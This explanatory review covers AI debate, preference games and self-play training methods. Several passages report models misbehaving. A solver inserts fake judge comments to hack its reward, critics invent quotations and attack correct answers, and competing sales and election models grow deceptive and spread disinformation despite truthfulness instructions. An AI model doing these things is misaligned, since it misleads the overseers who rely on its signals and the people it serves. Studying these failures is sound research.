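The argument works only if Ben knows where the mistake is. Suppose he has only seen a bank statement showing £49,000. He knows that Anna's total is wrong, but not which receipt she misstated. If he picks a half at random each time, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that receipt. Otherwise the judge reads a receipt that Anna reported correctly and sides with her. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) cites a protocol meant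 to reduce the problem, as well as theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win. Many questions that come up in conversation, such as whether someone gave good advice about a quarrel, also can't be reduced to one fact that a judge can look up.

### Training models to win debates

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested the idea on questions about short stories. The debaters, copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, could read the story, while the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of it that they quoted. The model first learned from existing debates. It then debated itself and learned, without using the correct answers, to favour speeches that made the judge more confident in its side.

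The judge chose the right answer 4 percentage points more often with the trained debaters than it did before they were trained. The researchers also trained "consultants", which argued for one answer without an opponent and were given the correct answer to defend half the time. As the consultants became more persuasive, the judge did not become more accurate.

Most of the gap between consultancy and debate disappeared when the judge read two consultants' speeches for opposite answers side by side, even though neither consultant had seen the other's speech. This suggests that debate's advantage came more from giving the judge a case for each answer than from rebuttal. However, only debate improved the judge's accuracy as training went on.

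The most direct evidence about debate as a training method comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training one Gemini model as both solver and critic. The solver answered a maths problem, and the critic argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker Gemini model, which stayed fixed during training, then voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

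| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| A program that checked the answer | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the exact checker. More usefully, accuracy then stayed near its peak. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a trainer without the correct answers would not have known when to stop. The solver learned to insert comments made to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

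Kenton and colleagues also looked for the circular progress seen in rock-paper-scissors. They paired solvers and critics from nearby points in training. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear cycle.

### How a critic can win without being right

The same experiments show that debaters can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every game. When the critic always wins, the solver gets the same reward for good and bad answers, so it learns nothing. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but 150 words can be too few to explain a subtle error.

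When the judge was weakened by switching off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost up to the level reached with the normal judge. However, the replies were not good discussion, since they used capital letters and accusations. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because attacking earned the reward.

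Researchers disagree about how much the critic needs to train. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by choosing the best of several outputs. Critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Both results could be right if a fixed critic is good enough at the start but falls behind as the solver changes. Choosing the best of several outputs might not reveal this decline.

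Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. About half the judges began with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a conversation with a single adviser produced no gain. The debates helped, but random guessing would have scored 50%, so rewards from such a judge would still be very noisy.

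With language models as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be chance. Groups of similar models also discussed the debates. Models in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, which suggests that false positions can be more persuasive. The pattern reversed in groups of different models.

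In tutoring, a critic would compete with the tutor over the judge's verdict on the lesson. If the pupil said "Oh, now it makes sense!" but never solved a new sum, the critic could point this out and the judge could check the transcript to confirm it. A complaint that the tutor sounded cold would be harder to check, and a critic rewarded for every successful complaint would make it too. Kenton and colleagues consider the move to subjective questions the most important open problem for their method.

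### When two replies compete for a preference

Debate adds an opponent who can criticise an answer. A simpler contest just asks which of two replies the judge prefers. If *P*(*y* beats *y*′) is the probability that the judge prefers reply *y* to reply *y*′, the payoff for *y* is

*P*(*y* beats *y*′) − ½

and *y*′ gets the negative of this. The game is zero-sum whatever the two replies are about.

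One reason to use comparisons directly is that preferences can form a cycle. An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, so if *y* scores higher than *y*′ and *y*′ scores higher than *y*″, then *y* must score higher than *y*″. Suppose three people rank three ways to spend a Sunday. The first ranks them outdoors, book, television. The second ranks them book, television, outdoors, and the third ranks them television, outdoors, book. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer going outdoors to reading, two prefer reading to television, and two prefer television to going outdoors, so no set of single scores can represent the group.

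*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cycle as a test. With the paper's numbers, the book beats television 90% of the time, outdoors beats the book 90% of the time, and television beats outdoors 80% of the time. The table shows the payoff to the reply on the left.

| | Against television | Against book | Against outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 0 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Book | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
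| Outdoors | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

Any policy that always gives the same reply loses to one of the others. The equilibrium is to recommend television with probability 4/11, the book with probability 3/11 and outdoors with probability 4/11. Against this mixture, television earns

−0.4 × 3/11 + 0.3 × 4/11 = 0

and so do the other two. No reply beats the mixture more than half the time.

Plain self-play has trouble reaching the equilibrium. SPPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization), a method from 2024, builds on the multiplicative weights algorithm and rewards each reply according to its win rate against the current policy. If all three replies start with a probability of one third, television wins 46.7% of comparisons, the book 50% and outdoors 53.3%, so training favours outdoors. But television wins more often as the policy recommends outdoors more, so training shifts towards television and then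 towards the book. Liu and colleagues found that SPPO circled away from the equilibrium in this game.

Rémi Munos and colleagues, who introduced Nash learning from human feedback, added a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. With the penalty, the latest policy converges instead of cycling. However, it converges to the equilibrium of a different game, one that also rewards resembling the reference model. If the reference model nearly always recommends television, the resulting policy will lean toward television too, and a policy that recommends the book can beat it more than half the time.

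COMAL keeps the penalty but updates the reference model. In each round, it solves the penalised game and makes the solution the reference for the next round. Liu and colleagues prove that no round moves the policy further from the true equilibrium, and that the latest policy converges to it. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also updates the reference periodically. With either method, a trainer can use the latest model instead of a mixture of past versions.

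### What a 50% guarantee is worth

Liu and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a mixture of two reward models as the judge. COMAL's replies won more than 60% of comparisons against every other trained version. Its closest rival, iterative IPO, beat the untrained model more often (94.2% of the time, versus 90.4% for COMAL) but lost to COMAL in 60.2% of comparisons. Equilibrium strategies in poker involve the same trade-off, since they are hard to beat but don't take full advantage of weak opponents.

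Those comparisons used the same judge as the training. When GPT-4 judged replies on two other benchmarks, COMAL scored higher than iterative IPO on one (53.5 against 50.6) and lower on the other (41.3 against 43.8). The lower score does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a win rate of at least 50% only under the judge that defines the game.

It also does not guarantee good advice. If a judge prefers a flattering reply to a candid one 70% of the time, flattery earns 0.2 and candour earns −0.2. The equilibrium is to flatter every time, and a method that converges perfectly will reach it. Even with an honest judge, the Sunday mixture recommends television to some people who would rather go for a walk, when asking what they enjoy would serve them better.

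This contest also gives the losing side no way to explain what is wrong with the winning reply. When Kenton and colleagues had their judge choose the better of two solutions to the same maths problem, without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Competition evidently does not prevent this exploitation if the rival has no way to expose a mistake.

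Some methods called "self-play" involve a different kind of contest. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) trains a model to favour example replies, often written by people, over replies by its own previous version. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to imitating the examples. The model can win only by becoming harder to distinguish from them, so at best it matches the data. AlphaGo Zero did not have this limit because it was not trained to imitate human games.

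### Competing for an audience

The person choosing between two replies may be a customer or voter whose interests differ from the contestants'. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for a simulated audience's approval in sales, elections and social media. In sales, a 6.3% increase in purchases came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception and disinformation increased even though the models were instructed to remain truthful.

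Two sellers competing for one customer are in a zero-sum game with each other, but the customer is not a player in it. A seller can win the sale with a false claim and leave the customer with a bad product. The minimax guarantee limits the sales a seller can lose to the rival, but not the harm to the customer.

These audiences were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for real customers, who can return a product or stop trusting a brand. But the direction of the effect is easy to believe, because contestants were rewarded as soon as the audience chose. A longer contest that counted returns against contestants would reward some kinds of honesty, but only where customers would eventually discover a lie.

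### Games in which the rules decide

A text game with fixed rules needs no audience. *SPIRAL* used tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker, and a simple negotiation over resources. The hope is that learning to win these games teaches the model to reason in ways that help on other tasks. In a comparison in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), *SPIRAL*'s training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 47.0.

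A model can soon learn all it can from three games. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent more. They kept the code that assigns rewards and hides private information the same, and the model wrote only the rules of each game. A model from another family then programmed the same rules without seeing the first version. If the two programs gave different winners, the system rejected the game as faulty. This produced 26 new games and, with different sizes, rules and notations, 336 variants.

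In training, the model first imitated the reasoning and moves of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, that had played the games against itself, and then played against its own copy. This second stage has to account for the advantage of moving first, so each player's average result is subtracted from the score. If the first player in some game averages 0.6, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. *SPIRAL* keeps a separate running average for each game and seat. Most of GameSmith's hundreds of game variants come up too rarely for this, so it combines recent results with an estimate based on similar games.

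The table gives average scores on 13 tests of maths, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the large model's moves, without its reasoning | 28.8 |
| Imitating its play in the three *SPIRAL* games | 60.6 |
| Imitating its solutions to ordinary reasoning problems | 60.8 |
| Imitating its play in GameSmith's games | 62.5 |
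| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

In the controls, training on the moves alone did harm, so the benefit came from the written reasoning behind them. Ordinary reasoning problems worked almost as well as games when the teacher and the amount of text were the same. Of the 19.4-point gain, 17 points came from imitating a larger model and only 2.4 from the model's own self-play.

In the three other models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. With *SPIRAL*'s credit assignment method, two of the four models got slightly worse during self-play on the same games. Mistral-Nemo learned much more from ordinary reasoning problems (53.7) than from imitating play in GameSmith's games (47.9). The comparison of self-play methods also did not include a version that spent the same effort on reinforcement learning with maths problems, so it does not show that opponents were necessary.

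The variety of games mattered more than the number of recorded games. With the number of records held constant, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5. With all the families included, scores hardly rose after about 1,000 records. These results are encouraging for reasoning, but none of the 13 tests involves a conversation. A model could do well on all of them and still tutor badly, for example by explaining common denominators to a pupil who needed to be asked a question first.

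### A question-setter against a solver

The contest can also be about the task itself, as with the Challenger and the Solver in *Language Self-Play*. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, applies a related idea to programming tasks, where running the code gives the correct answer. The trainer wants a steady supply of questions just beyond the solver's current ability.

A setter that earns whatever the solver loses does best by asking something impossible. Noam Brown's example, 30-digit multiplication, is only slightly less extreme. Later systems therefore changed the setter's reward. In the table, *p* is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the formulas for Absolute Zero and a similar system, R-Zero.

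| Solver's success rate *p* | Strict contest: 1 − *p* | Absolute Zero: 1 − *p*, but 0 if *p* = 0 | R-Zero: 1 − 2·\|*p* − ½\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both give up the strict zero-sum property, since the setter's reward now depends on the solver succeeding sometimes. Neither reward measures whether the question is worth solving. For example, under Absolute Zero's rule, the setter earns a reward of 0.9 for a long multiplication that the solver gets right one time in ten. R-Zero also treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so the setter earns the full reward for an ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers evenly between two options.

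Yu and colleagues report that both systems often stop improving early and sometimes get worse. Their remedy, R-Few, gives the setter up to five human-written examples at a time, drawn from 1% to 5% of a collection of 232,000. The solver trains mainly on questions of medium difficulty. On nine benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9 before training, 53.7 with R-Zero and 56.7 with R-Few using 5% of the examples. A model trained on the whole collection averaged 56.0.

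Questions can also become repetitive without sharing wording. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but a puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same steps as one about cars and wheels. Li, He and colleagues found that the questions' underlying solutions grew more alike even as the measured repetition fell. They translated each question into a short program for solving it and penalised programs that resembled earlier ones. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the maths average from R-Zero's 49.1 to 52.6, and the model kept improving for five rounds.

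### Exact answers to useless questions

Scoring the solver perfectly does not stop the setter from drifting toward unhelpful problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean, so a wrong proof could never earn a reward. Their setter wrote easier problems related to theorems the solver had not yet proved. When rewarded only for difficulty, it began to join conclusions with "or". Eventually more than 80% of its problems had this form, and they no longer helped the solver with the original theorems.

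The researchers added a third role, the Guide, which is a fixed copy of the starting model lightly trained on the required format. It scores each problem for clarity and relevance to the unsolved theorem, and the setter's reward is this score multiplied by the difficulty score. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of a set of about 3,300 problems than a 671-billion-parameter model. But the small model had the advantage of training on these problems and making up to 1,600 attempts at each, while the large model had four. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, and the estimated long-run success rate was 7% higher with the Guide.

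The Guide also brings a judge back into a system that seemed not to need one, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether a theorem is worth proving. The researchers based the Guide's instructions on their own reading of the problems produced in a long trial, and told it to mark down problems with the faults they had seen.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, try to measure a task's usefulness instead of judging it. Their setter writes a task and a hint, and its reward is the difference between the solver's results with and without the hint. An impossible task earns 0 − 0 = 0 and a trivial one earns 1 − 1 = 0. A task that the solver completes 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it earns 0.5. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.3 points higher on average across eight benchmarks than with the best method using a fixed set of tasks. The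 reward still depends on a fair hint, since one that gave away the answer would make a long multiplication look useful.

This reward could suit tutoring better than a strict contest, which would favour a pupil who refuses to learn. Under *SPADE*'s rule, the setter would do better to invent a pupil with a hidden misconception, such as adding the denominators when adding fractions, and give that misconception as the hint. The setter's reward would be highest when a tutor who knew about the misconception could correct it and one who didn't would fail. The tutor would have to learn to ask questions that reveal the misconception to close that gap. The experiments so far have used games and software tools, and a simulated pupil would still need to forget explanations as easily as a real one does.
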